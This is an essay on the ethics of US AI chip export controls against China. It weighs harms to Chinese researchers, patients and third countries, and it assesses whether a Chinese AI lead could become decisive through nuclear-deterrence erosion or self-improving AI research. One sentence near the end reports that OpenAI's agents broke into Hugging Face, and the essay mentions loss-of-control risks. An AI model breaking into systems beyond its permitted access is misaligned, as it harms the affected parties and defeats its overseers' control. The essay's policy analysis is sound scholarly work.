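It's hard to say which side of these lines chip controls fall on. A runner who won't lend a competitor his spare shoes hasn't jostled anybody, but one who gets every shoe shop in town to turn the competitor away has done more than run faster. One way to judge is to ask what would persuade Smith's spectators. A spectator from Brazil has no reason to side with America just because it wants to win, but would have one if a Chinese victory would endanger Brazil too. The argument for controls therefore has to rest on dangers that outsiders share.

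Mill also wrote about goods that people can use for good or ill, such as poison. He thought that a government restricts buyers' liberty when it tries to make a product hard to obtain, but that it would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. Since poison also has useful purposes, he proposed that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would make it hard to misuse the poison undetected. The location tracking in the proposed Chip Security Act is similar, and someone persuaded by Mill would want to try it before a ban. But a register deters poisoners because a court can punish them afterwards, and no court could take back a military advantage that China had already gained from the chips.

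Mill warned that governments easily abuse their power to prevent crime, because almost any freedom could make some crime easier. A similar risk arises with Chinese AI labs, which need electricity, office buildings and mathematics graduates as well as chips. If helping those labs were reason enough to withhold a product, the US government could justify withholding nearly anything.

Mill and Smith had in mind people who live in one society, whereas the United States and China share few rules. Both do belong to the World Trade Organization, which limits export bans but makes an exception for a member's essential security interests. The United States holds that each member may judge for itself what those interests are, which would let members justify many bans.

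Some duties don't depend on an agreement. Terror bombing would be wrong even if nobody had signed a treaty against it. Rules of fair play depend more on others keeping them, since a country that followed them when its rival didn't might lose.

But an American official who says that no common rules apply between the two countries can't also say that Chinese labs accepted the rules. DeepSeek can't complain when OpenAI releases a better model, because it chose to enter a market where that happens. It never agreed to a contest in which a government may cut off a competitor's supplies, though. DeepSeek may have known that Washington could do this, but knowing about a risk doesn't mean consenting to it.

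### From a better model to sabotage

Suppose an American company or the American government wants to stay ahead of a Chinese lab. Its options differ in whether it withholds something or interferes, whose property is involved, and who has agreed.

| Action | Withholding or interfering | Whose property | Who has not agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a better model | Neither | One's own | The rival lab, but nobody needs its agreement |
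| Hiring the rival's engineers | Neither, if they are free to leave | Nobody owns the engineers | The rival lab |
| Refusing to sell one's own chips | Withholding | One's own | The buyer |
| Forbidding a third country to sell | Interfering | The foreign seller's | The buyer and perhaps the seller and its government |
| Refusing access because of a buyer's ownership | Withholding | One's own | The buyer |
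| Sabotaging a data centre | Interfering, by force | The rival's | The rival lab |

A company that builds a better model takes only customers from its competitors, and those customers choose for themselves. It may endanger the public by working too fast, but its competitors have no more grounds to complain about that than anyone else.

Hiring a rival's engineers deprives the rival of people it depends on. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said his first hope was that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, for Anthropic or another company. That would hurt DeepSeek, but the engineers would decide. Whether slowing DeepSeek is the means or a side effect depends on why the new employer hires them. If it wants their skill, it would hire them even if DeepSeek could replace them immediately. If it pays them to sit idle, it gains only from DeepSeek's loss. If it pays them to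 bring trade secrets, it goes beyond Mill's limits.

A seller who refuses to sell its own chips withholds a benefit. Many people think harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction, and Quinn defended a rights-based version of this view in a companion paper on doing and allowing. Anthropic is clearly withholding a benefit when it refuses to sell Claude to Chinese customers. American chip controls are a less clear case, because the chips belong to Nvidia, which wants to sell them. The government overrides both the seller and the buyer, though Nvidia can at least challenge a rule in American courts and lobby Congress to change it.

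A refusal does more harm when the buyer has no other supplier. It is also harder to justify when the buyer has come to rely on the seller. If ASML stopped repairing a machine it had already sold, the customer would eventually lose the use of something it had paid for.

When Washington forbids a Dutch company to sell to China, it goes beyond withholding American goods and interferes in a sale that the buyer and seller both want and that the Dutch government might allow. American officials can reply that the machines contain American technology, which gives them some claim to a say, but a weak one if the American share is small. Dutch consent matters more, because a country may withhold its own goods to protect an ally's security as well as its own. The MATCH Act would have Washington impose the controls even without that consent. The Chinese buyer would lose the same machine whether or not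 the Dutch agreed, but if they didn't, Washington would also wrong them, unless it had a good enough reason to override them.

Anthropic's rule against companies with majority Chinese ownership applies to its own product, so in that respect it is milder than coercing the Dutch. But a firm in Singapore can lose access because of who owns it, whatever it has done. Ownership may be a sensible proxy for obedience to Beijing, since Beijing can put pressure on owners and outsiders can check ownership more easily. The rule would be fairer if a firm could show that the proxy was wrong in its case. A person can't change nationality as easily as a firm can change owners, which made the American order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models harder to defend.

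Sabotaging a data centre forcibly interferes with something the lab already has. Mill and Smith would both rule it out as a way to win, and it violates a right, so even on Quinn's restricted view the intention to slow the lab makes it worse. It could also kill people or start a war. Sabotage and an export ban might each delay a lab by six months. Slowing the lab is the means in both cases, yet sabotage is much harder to justify, so intention can't explain the difference. The better explanation is that a saboteur takes or destroys what belongs to the lab, while a seller who refuses only declines to add to it. Sabotage might still be right if a lab were about to lose control of a very dangerous system and nothing else could stop it, but fear that a competitor may pull ahead in a few years is not nearly enough to justify it.

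### An adviser who profits

Murrell's joke is partly about motives. The policy works by slowing Chinese labs, but we can't infer from this whether Anthropic's profit is one of Amodei's reasons for recommending it. Outsiders can't settle that question, and the answer doesn't determine whether the controls are right. That depends on whether they prevent a grave danger without doing too much harm.

His interest does affect how far we should trust claims we can't check. Anyone can follow his reasoning that better training methods make each chip more valuable. But when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, he declined to give an exact figure, and readers had to take his word for it. He used the estimate to argue that DeepSeek's low costs were not unusual. The estimate may still be right, but his interest is a reason to look for independent confirmation.

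An adviser can also mislead by leaving out inconvenient facts. Listening to people with the opposite interest helps, and Nvidia has a strong reason to look for mistakes in Anthropic's case. But averaging two biased estimates doesn't give a true one, and neither company has much reason to speak up for the patient in Chengdu.

Mill considered whether the state may punish people who profit by promoting what it regards as an evil, such as the keepers of gambling-houses. He saw considerable force in the argument that a state may limit the influence of people who can't be impartial, but he wouldn't say whether that justified punishing them. He was more definite that the state shouldn't ban the sale of alcohol, since alcohol has legitimate uses, but may impose restrictions on dealers and require guarantees from them because they profit from drunkenness.

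Officials need what AI companies know about chips and models. They could ask people with no money at stake to check the companies' estimates, and they could keep Anthropic out of decisions about which of its competitors to put on the Entity List. The same precautions should apply to Nvidia when it advises officials on which chips are safe to sell.

### What would justify the harm

A government that deliberately slows another country's labs should be able to show that the threat is grave, that its action has a real prospect of success, and that the action is necessary and proportionate. These four conditions also appear in familiar accounts of justified self-defence and war.

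Domination by a hostile state would be a grave threat, and so would the loss of control over very powerful AI. Losing market share isn't one. If it were, any company could justifiably ask its government to cripple a competitor. The danger also has to depend, at least in part, on what the labs would do with the chips. A government that fears China's navy can't justify denying chips to a lab whose work makes no difference to the navy.

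Washington also needs a realistic chance of success, though not certainty. If Chinese labs soon got the same computing power elsewhere, Washington would have done harm for nothing. Success also has to mean preventing the threat itself, not merely lengthening the lead.

The necessity condition permits a harmful measure only if no less harmful one would achieve the aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. By the same reasoning, America should accept some expense or risk to spare people who play no part in the threat. It could exempt hospitals, or let companies sell supervised access to their models for drug research, even if enforcing the rules took money and a few users got around them. It could also warn buyers early enough for them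 to find another supplier. And if China would keep an agreement that removed the same danger, withholding the chips wouldn't be necessary.

Proportionality requires that the expected good be large enough to justify all the harm, including the side effects. The controls do some harm now in order to reduce a danger that may never arrive. A small reduction in the chance of an enormous catastrophe could still be worth that harm, but this depends as much on the size of the reduction as on the size of the catastrophe. If McMahan is right, slowing the labs deliberately also requires a stronger justification than causing them the same loss as a side effect. The method matters too, since a danger that justified refusing to sell American chips might not justify forcing the Dutch to stop selling their machines.

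## What is owed to the people who bear the cost?

Whether chip controls do more good than harm depends partly on whose harm counts and how much. An American official might give a loss in Chengdu less weight than the same loss in Chicago, or none at all.

### Who loses, and what

A shortage of chips affects Chinese engineers first. A researcher at DeepSeek who can't get enough computing time runs fewer experiments, and a competitor abroad may publish the method she was about to test. Her employer may lose customers and investors. These losses matter, but they are mostly of income, achievement and prestige.

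Ordinary people in China have lost little so far. Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, so a student in Chengdu with a free Chinese model can do roughly what an American could do last spring. If the controls worked as Anthropic hopes, the gap would grow to a year or two. If AI were speeding up medical research by then, as Amodei expects, a delay that long could lead to deaths. A more effective policy may therefore do more harm to people who have nothing to do with the Chinese army.

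Losses in third countries depend on what the American government requires of them. A data centre in Malaysia now needs an American licence to buy advanced chips, while a nearby competitor headquartered in the United States is usually exempt. American officials have a reason to treat the two differently, because they can more easily punish an American company that lets chips reach China. But the Malaysian company carries this burden because of what other people might do.

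Governments that buy AI also face pressure to choose a supplier. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told senators that America should supply the world with American models, on American chips, in American data centres. He argued that the country whose AI infrastructure spreads most widely will have great influence over how AI develops. A country such as Kenya or Indonesia can bargain with two competing suppliers, but it loses that advantage if one makes it give up the other. Relying on American models is also a risk, as foreign customers learned in June 2026 when Anthropic switched off its newest ones.

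### May a state put its own citizens first?

Most people think a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners. Citizens pay for its services, obey its laws and help keep one another safe, and the government acts in their name. On this view, the US government may reserve scarce chips for Americans even if a Chinese scientist would make better use of them.

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, points out that people ordinarily believe governments must do more to help their own citizens, but also that in several ways they must be more careful not to harm foreigners. Under international law as he describes it, a government may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory even if this harms its own farmers downstream, but it may not dam a river that flows into another country if this harms farmers there. American law at the time capped what the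 operator of a nuclear reactor had to pay after an accident at $560 million. If an accident in Detroit had polluted Canada, the cap would not have limited Canadians' claims.

One explanation is that a country is like a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, while outsiders get neither. Goodin rejects this because countries don't choose their members by how much they contribute. They often deny full membership to foreign workers who contribute a great deal, and they rightly keep citizens with severe disabilities who may never contribute more than they receive.

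Goodin's own explanation starts from duties that everyone owes to everyone. If a hundred bathers all rush to save a drowning swimmer, they get in one another's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Goodin thinks each state similarly has special responsibility for certain people because this is an efficient way to look after everybody. On this view, a state's duties to its citizens are real, but they get all their force from the general duties, which can override them when this division of responsibility fails.

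Goodin holds that when the state assigned to protect someone is unwilling or unable to do so, all states together become responsible for that person. The Uyghurs are in this position because their own government persecutes them. This gives the US government a reason to keep chips from the security agencies in Xinjiang that doesn't depend on American interests. It also gives the US government some responsibility for a Chinese patient if the Chinese government neglects her. Goodin compares states to lawyers, who may argue as hard as they like for their own clients only if everyone else has a lawyer too.

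A critic could reply that Goodin relies too much on law as a guide to morality, since states may protect foreigners from dams and pollution for fear of retaliation. Even if Goodin is right, his examples don't show that refusing to sell chips wrongs anybody, because he treats withdrawing trade as a harm that people are normally free to cause unless they have a contract. Washington can therefore appeal to partiality much more convincingly when it keeps American chips for Americans than when it makes a Dutch company turn away a customer.

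Cosmopolitans hold that a foreigner's loss counts as much as a compatriot's, but they can still allow limited special duties. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* considers someone who must choose between helping a person close to her and helping a needier stranger. It discusses Samuel Scheffler's search for a position between treating the two alike and ignoring the stranger.

An invented example shows how this dispute can decide whether an official should support chip controls. Suppose the controls bring Americans benefits worth 100, after subtracting what companies such as Nvidia lose, and do harm worth 160 to people abroad. Let *w* be the weight the official gives to foreigners, where 1 means they count as much as Americans. The controls do more good than harm if 100 is greater than 160 × *w*, so she should support them only if *w* is below 0.625. Now suppose the lead also makes AI safer for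 everyone, and that this is worth 90 to people abroad. Their net loss falls to 70, so the controls do more good than harm even if *w* is 1.

| Weight given to foreigners (*w*) | Result if only Americans benefit | Result if everyone also gains safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 0.5 | +20 | +65 |
| 1 | −60 | +30 |

Sacks wants America to keep its AI lead so that it can dominate. That argument can't appeal to a cosmopolitan, who counts everyone's interests equally, because it gives foreigners' interests less weight. Amodei wants the lead for safety, and his argument can appeal to a cosmopolitan provided that the lead really does make people abroad safer.

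The arithmetic leaves out rights. A government may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners living abroad, however useful they would be. Goodin's examples also suggest that some harms to foreigners should have a weight above 1. At a weight of 1.5, the foreign loss of 160 counts as 240, which is more than the combined gain of 190 to Americans and foreigners.

Third countries have the clearest claim to compensation, because they don't threaten America and have little say in its laws. Washington could give a trustworthy Malaysian data centre the same exemption as an American one, or guarantee its access to American models. It could also share the cost of complying with the controls. If the controls are worth as much to America as their supporters believe, America can afford these measures.

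### When may people pay for what their government does?

Philosophers have argued about who may bear the cost of economic sanctions. *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines sanctions as the deliberate withdrawal of normal trade or finance in response to a target's political behaviour. In *Economic Statecraft*, Cécile Fabre defends some uses of sanctions, and of conditions on aid and debt relief, as ways to protect human rights.

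Many sanctions work by making people suffer until their government gives in. Gordon, in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine*, compares them to a siege. When food and fuel run short, the army and the leadership take what is left, and the people with the least say in policy suffer most. She wrote during the sanctions on Iraq and cited an estimate that they had killed 237,000 children under five. Surveys after Saddam Hussein's fall have cast serious doubt on figures of that size, but her objection doesn't depend on the exact number, because a government that starves children to influence their rulers is using those children as a means.

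*More Ethical than Not* (1999) replies that sanctions have gone wrong because governments designed and carried them out badly, and that this doesn't make all sanctions unethical. James Pattison also opposes rejecting sanctions outright. He thinks we should compare them with the real alternatives, which can include war or leaving victims without help.

Chip controls are much less harmful than a siege. Nobody will starve because they can't buy an H200, and the plan doesn't require people in Chengdu to suffer until they protest. Like an arms embargo, the controls work by what the encyclopedia calls direct denial, which means withholding something the target needs for the activity that worries the country imposing them.

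Gordon gives a good reason not to assume that an economic loss is mild. Losing $1,000 is an annoyance for a well-off person, but it may leave a poor family without heating for the winter. Similarly, a large lab that can't buy more chips can still use the thousands it has, while a hospital's research group may have to abandon its project.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers allow sanctions to make civilians' lives somewhat worse for a good enough cause. But sanctions must not threaten anyone's survival or seriously damage people's health, and they must leave people access to food, medicine and shelter. By this standard, the US government may delay millions of people's access to a better chatbot, but it should make an exception for medical research if the delay would lead to deaths.

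Christiansen and Powers also argue that people can share responsibility for what their government does if they support it or fail to oppose it. They apply this only to democracies where opposition doesn't bring serious penalties. Chinese citizens can't vote the Communist Party out, and those who oppose it publicly risk prison. By this test, American voters are more responsible for chip controls than ordinary Chinese citizens are for the camps in Xinjiang.

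Consent might justify some of the harm. Many black South Africans supported sanctions against apartheid even though they expected to suffer from them. Gordon accepts that their consent changed the ethics of that case, but says it doesn't justify other sanctions, just as a boxer's consent doesn't justify hitting people in general. No one has asked Chinese citizens whether they would accept slower AI in return for a weaker security state. Some might, but saying so would be dangerous for them.

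The danger is mostly in the future, which is a harder problem for supporters of the controls. Philosophers who judge sanctions by the rules of just war allow them against an attack that is under way or imminent, or against grave abuses of human rights. They rule out sanctions meant to prevent an attack that may come years later, which is one of the main purposes of chip controls. This standard seems too strict when a country is only refusing to sell its own goods. A shopkeeper needn't wait until an attack is imminent before refusing to sell someone a gun. The standard is more reasonable when Washington wants to override an ally or interfere with something the buyer already owns.

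Noam Zohar argues that a state becomes an accomplice if it sells weapons to a government it suspects will use them against its own people. The state must therefore refuse to sell, even if the buyer would get the weapons elsewhere. This is a strong argument against selling chips to police agencies in Xinjiang. It is weaker against general sales, because the same chip can be used to track Uyghurs or to design drugs. Critics also object that an accomplice has to know about the crime, or at least that mere suspicion isn't enough. If suspicion were enough, exporters would have to stop selling almost everything to repressive governments, perhaps including food.

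### Engineers who are "beholden" to the state

Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's researchers were "beholden" to an authoritarian government. Being beholden is a reason to fear what they might build, but also a reason not to blame them, because they didn't choose that government and may be unable to refuse it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) likewise says that Chinese-controlled companies would struggle to resist official pressure, whatever their staff wanted.

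Several philosophers who apply the rules of war to sanctions treat only the people who plan or carry out the objectionable policy as legitimate targets. By that standard, an engineer who builds a system for tracking Uyghurs is a legitimate target, but one who makes a general model better at mathematics isn't, even if the army later downloads it. She may know that the army could use her work, but anyone who publishes useful research knows that too.

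Quarantine is a better comparison for the second engineer. A health officer may confine a traveller who has caught a dangerous disease through no fault of her own. He must have good evidence that she is a danger, and should confine her for no longer than necessary, treat her decently and tell her which test she must pass to be released. An engineer who can't get chips loses far less than the traveller does, so weaker evidence may be enough. But if she is innocent too, Washington shouldn't treat her loss as a punishment, and it should try to keep the loss small.

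It also matters whether she loses a benefit or a right. She has no right to buy Nvidia's chips, but she has a right to keep her own work and to leave her employer. A government would need a much stronger reason to interfere with those rights. Still, a benefit such as a new cancer drug may matter more to a patient than many things they have a right to.

### Would everyone share the benefits?

Amodei's answer to such worries is his 2025 proposal that American companies rent their models to Chinese drug developers. This would help a patient in Chengdu only if an American company sold the access, both governments allowed it, and the company could tell drug developers from people who would misuse the model.

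Anthropic had already barred companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from using its commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). In September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations anywhere whose ownership puts them under the control of such countries, including any that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. Three months later Chhabra told the Senate that no other leading AI company had gone so far.

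Anthropic's reasons are that Chinese law can force companies to share data or work with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad could distil Claude or use it to build products that end up helping the army. Anthropic adds that Chinese-controlled companies might use its models to compete with American and allied companies, which is a commercial reason as much as a security one.

The announcement makes no exception for medicine. Suppose two drug companies in Singapore are working on the same cancer. If a Chinese company owns 51 percent of one and 49 percent of the other, the first loses access to Claude and the second may be able to keep it, although their research is equally harmless.

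Other American companies haven't filled the gap. OpenAI has blocked traffic from China since 2024. When the block began, Microsoft said that eligible business customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, which suggests paid access can work on a limited scale. The newest models may be harder to get, even for friendly countries, as Washington's restrictions in 2026 showed.

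The Chinese government is also responsible for part of the problem. It has long blocked ChatGPT. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment, and they let regulators act against foreign services that don't comply. These rules don't cover a company's internal use, so a drug developer might be able to use an American model for its own research. But China also restricts sending genetic data abroad, which could rule out some of the most useful medical work. Even if Anthropic changed its policy, the patient in Chengdu might not benefit until China changed its rules too.

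Telling good uses from bad ones is difficult as well. A model can refuse obviously dangerous requests, but a question about how a virus enters cells may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Large customers also create a risk of distillation, because the access a big drug company needs would give an AI lab plenty of answers to train on. Anthropic could begin with a few hospitals and drug developers whose staff it had checked, limit their usage and keep records of their questions. Some cheating would still be possible, but far less than if it sold to everyone.

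Until someone offers this kind of access, supporters of the controls can't count its benefits against the harm. People in China may still gain in other ways. An American company could use AI to invent a drug and sell it there without sharing the model or the chips. But this depends on trade staying open and on prices that Chinese patients can afford, and China would be buying drugs that its own scientists might have discovered.

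### What a peaceful world asks of a hostile one

If China and the United States trusted each other, hardly anyone would want to stop their labs from trading, sharing methods and hiring each other's staff. The controls may still be justified now, just as locks may be justified where there are burglars even though people with honest neighbours don't need them.

However, Amodei's remark that his view "would be completely different" if China had liberalised raises a problem for his argument. A democratic China would remove his fear of authoritarian rule, but only some of his fear of a race between evenly matched countries. Two democracies might find it easier to make and verify an agreement, but they could still race. If he wouldn't hinder a democratic China, his case for hindering China now must rest more on his worry about authoritarian rule than on his worry about racing.

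John Rawls's distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory helps separate what the two countries owe each other now from what they would owe each other in a better world. Ideal theory is about which rules would be fair if everyone followed them and conditions were good enough to make this possible. Non-ideal theory is about what to do when some won't follow them. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argued that we should then look for policies that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to bring the ideal closer. So a country that faces a hostile rival may do things that would be wrong between friendly countries, but it should do them in a way that makes friendly relations more likely.

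Rawls allowed well-ordered countries to deny economic help to "outlaw" states, which attack others or violate basic human rights, and to keep them out of cooperative arrangements. He thought that even in war, well-ordered countries must distinguish an outlaw state's leaders from its civilians and show by their conduct what kind of peace they want. He also thought that a country that isn't a liberal democracy deserves toleration if it is "decent", meaning that it is peaceful, respects basic human rights and consults its people. Because of the repression in Xinjiang, China doesn't meet this standard, but it could do so without becoming a liberal democracy. If Amodei means that the controls should last until China is liberal, he is asking for more than Rawls would.

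On this approach, several duties remain even when the countries are hostile. One is to keep the restrictions narrow. Amodei told ChinaTalk that there was no reason to ban sales of game consoles to China. An exemption for hospitals with small clusters of chips would also reduce America's lead only slightly. However, narrow rules are easier to get around, and *In Defense of Smart Sanctions* notes that Gordon doubts targeted sanctions succeed more often than traditional ones.

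Washington should also prefer measures it can reverse. A chip sold to China stays there if relations get worse, but an American data centre can cut off a customer in minutes. Amodei made this point in 2025 when he said he was less worried about Chinese companies renting chips in America than about their owning them, though he wanted to stop large-scale renting eventually. Renting out modest amounts of computing power would let Chinese scientists do useful work while America kept the ability to cut them off. Renting isn't completely safe, because a customer who has trained a model can keep it when the rental ends. Controls aren't fully reversible either, because lifting them can't give engineers back the years in which they might have done their best work.

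People harmed by a restriction should know what would end it. Washington hasn't said publicly what China would have to do to buy the best chips again. The AI Overwatch Act would keep its ban in place for at least 18 months, but a minimum period doesn't give China a condition to meet. Useful conditions would be changes that Beijing could make and others could check, such as opening its largest data centres to inspectors or closing the surveillance programme in Xinjiang. Amodei said that the plan couldn't be just to "crush our adversaries", and that in the long run everyone should have all the uses of AI, under some form of international governance. The only thing he said would bring that closer was an American lead.

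Individual researchers deserve a welcome even when their governments are hostile. Amodei said he had "no beef" with talented engineers wherever they worked, and thought that contact between researchers was probably the best hope for cooperation. American policy has not consistently welcomed Chinese students. Spying is a real danger, and Beijing can pressure a researcher through her family at home. These risks justify checking what she has done and limiting what she can see at work, but not turning away everyone with a Chinese passport.

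Some researchers will stay in China because they have parents to look after or because it is their home. Amodei hoped that those who stayed at DeepSeek would take the risks of AI seriously, and said he would be happy for them to copy Anthropic's safety methods. American labs can share most of these methods without giving up any of their lead, and sharing them would protect Americans too.

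## How dangerous would it be for the rival to lead?

A government that deliberately slows another country's labs needs a grave threat to justify doing so, and Amodei thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he warned that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America shouldn't simply stop developing AI, but objects that Amodei never explains how a better model would lead to domination. At least four things would have to happen:

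1. Chinese labs build better models than American ones.
2. China turns those models into a large military or economic advantage.
3. The advantage lasts long enough for China to dominate other countries.
4. China's government uses its position to do serious harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first step has an even chance and each later step has an even chance of following the one before. The whole sequence then has about a 6 percent chance of happening. That would still be alarming if it ended in permanent rule by a dictatorship. But an official who thinks the sequence is nearly certain will accept much more harm to prevent it than one who puts it at 6 percent.

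### Getting ahead

Chinese models still trail American ones by about half a year, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures showing that the gap has narrowed quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. These figures exaggerate the trend, because a test can't separate two models once both get most of the answers right. They also show China catching up, which is easier than overtaking because a lab can get close by copying the leader but needs its own ideas to get ahead.

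Abiri reports that America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China in 2025, so China would need much better methods or many more chips to take an overall lead.

China could still get ahead in one dangerous area. Bauschard imagines a Chinese system that attacks American weapons and infrastructure through their software, while American systems can't detect the attacks or recover from them. That would be a serious threat even if American models were better at mathematics. But a Chinese model that topped a general leaderboard for a month might not be a threat to anyone.

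### From models to power

As long as America can destroy Chinese cities in reply to an attack, China can't conquer it. Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could change this, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos within minutes and shoot down any missiles that survived. Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has made this impossible, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s.

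If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, a defender can't keep up, because the rival can always afford more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. AI might also make it affordable to track submarines with radar satellites that detect their wakes and underwater drones that follow them.

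Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only bring its price down to that of the missile. He supports his forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend about half to 70 percent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, noting that the price of specialised parts also includes a lot of engineering and testing.

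A bigger problem is that Pimpale assumes the rival's costs stay the same. A rival six months behind would get the same savings six months later, long before anyone could launch tens of thousands of interceptors, so his scenario needs a lead of years. AI might also help the defender hide its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI could be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an attacker than at finding every submarine.

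A smaller advantage could matter too. Prasad and Welch's *AI Race* compares the competition over AI to the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. Neither country could win that race for good, but each feared falling behind. A Chinese army with much better drones might take Taiwan even if America's nuclear weapons still protected America itself.

Industrial capacity makes this more plausible. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue in Lawfare's *The AI Race Isn't Real* that factories and electricity will limit what anyone can do with a better model. In 2024 China added roughly a third as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has, not more than the whole grid, as they write. But China still has enormous industrial capacity, so their argument is a better reason to doubt that America could dominate China than to doubt that China could dominate America.

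Dominating the whole world's economy would be harder. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a future in which AI keeps speeding up economic growth. In its simplest example, every country gets the technology at once, and a country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the others if they trade among themselves. Forethought concludes that a country ahead in AI might outgrow the rest, but only if it tried hard.

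### Could a lead of months become permanent?

The best reason to fear even a short lead by the rival is AI that improves AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which add to the workforce for the next round. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The group estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

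The loop will speed up only if the growing workforce outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists express this balance as a number, *r*. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, stays at the same rate if *r* is 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else held progress back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

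If China reached this speed six months before America, then in those six months it would make as much progress as takes about five years at today's pace. America would be only six months behind on the calendar, but China might have weapons that America couldn't yet counter. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way. They also write that automation hasn't reached the necessary threshold, that the estimates of *r* rest on limited data, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the loop.

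Arbel and Tokson expect leads to shrink because ideas spread. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, without explaining how it worked, but other labs then knew the approach was worth trying. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, but those leads depended on factories and skills, which rivals can't download.

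If China led, American labs could learn from it in the same way, especially while Chinese labs publish their weights. But Beijing might forbid them to publish the weights of their strongest models, judging by its draft export controls. And a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* predicts that secrets will stop leaking once AI systems do the research, because hardly any people will know them.

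Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead, since returns usually diminish and a rival could start the same loop soon afterwards. The estimates of *r* already account for diminishing returns, so they are more direct evidence on that point, though far from conclusive. Starting soon afterwards may not help the rival if the leader uses its few months of superiority to disarm it. That would take an attack or a credible threat of one, and Arbel and Tokson think people should discuss this openly instead of calling it "winning".

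If a Chinese lead matters little because ideas spread, an American lead should shrink for the same reason. Abiri makes this point against people who want to drop safety rules in order to win. He argues that their plan works only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, and coming first adds more security than careless development takes away, and he doubts all three.

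### What would China's government do with its lead?

The evidence of repression at home is strong. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app used by police in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for behavior as ordinary as using too much electricity. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups there might amount to crimes against humanity. A government that did this with older technology would probably use better technology for the same purpose.

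China doesn't need to lead the world in AI to surveil Uyghurs. Its security agencies can do so with a model two years behind America's. The repression in Xinjiang is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese lead over America would make Uyghurs' lives worse.

There is less evidence about how China would treat countries it could dominate. China threatens Taiwan and presses territorial claims against its neighbours in the South China Sea. This shows that it may use force over territory it regards as its own, but not that it wants to govern Europe or America. Abiri quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, warning in 2023 against using AI to seek military hegemony. A government that feared domination would say this, but so might one that hoped to dominate others later. Countries can also become more ambitious as they grow stronger.

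Amodei also worries that Chinese projects would run loss-of-control risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Such an accident could harm everyone even if China dominated nobody. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it's hard to accept that American companies are so clearly more careful than Chinese ones.

### If winning would be decisive

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the strongest apparent reason to race for superintelligence, that the first country to build it could overpower every other army, is also a reason not to race. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. People who want such a programme must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They must also believe that governments understand this and care above all about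 survival, since otherwise America would have no determined rival to beat. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these beliefs, but ask what would follow if both were true.

One result is a high risk of war. If China saw that America would soon be able to disarm it, attacking American data centres might look safer than waiting. America could escape this danger in three ways, but none of them is reassuring:

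- China might not understand what was at stake. In that case America would have no reason to race.
- America might keep the project secret. That would be very difficult, because the project would need huge data centres and a great deal of power.
- China might expect to win. It would believe this only in a very close race, where neither side had time to spare for safety.

Good security doesn't solve the problem. China keeps up if its spies can steal American research, but stopping them gives China more reason to attack.

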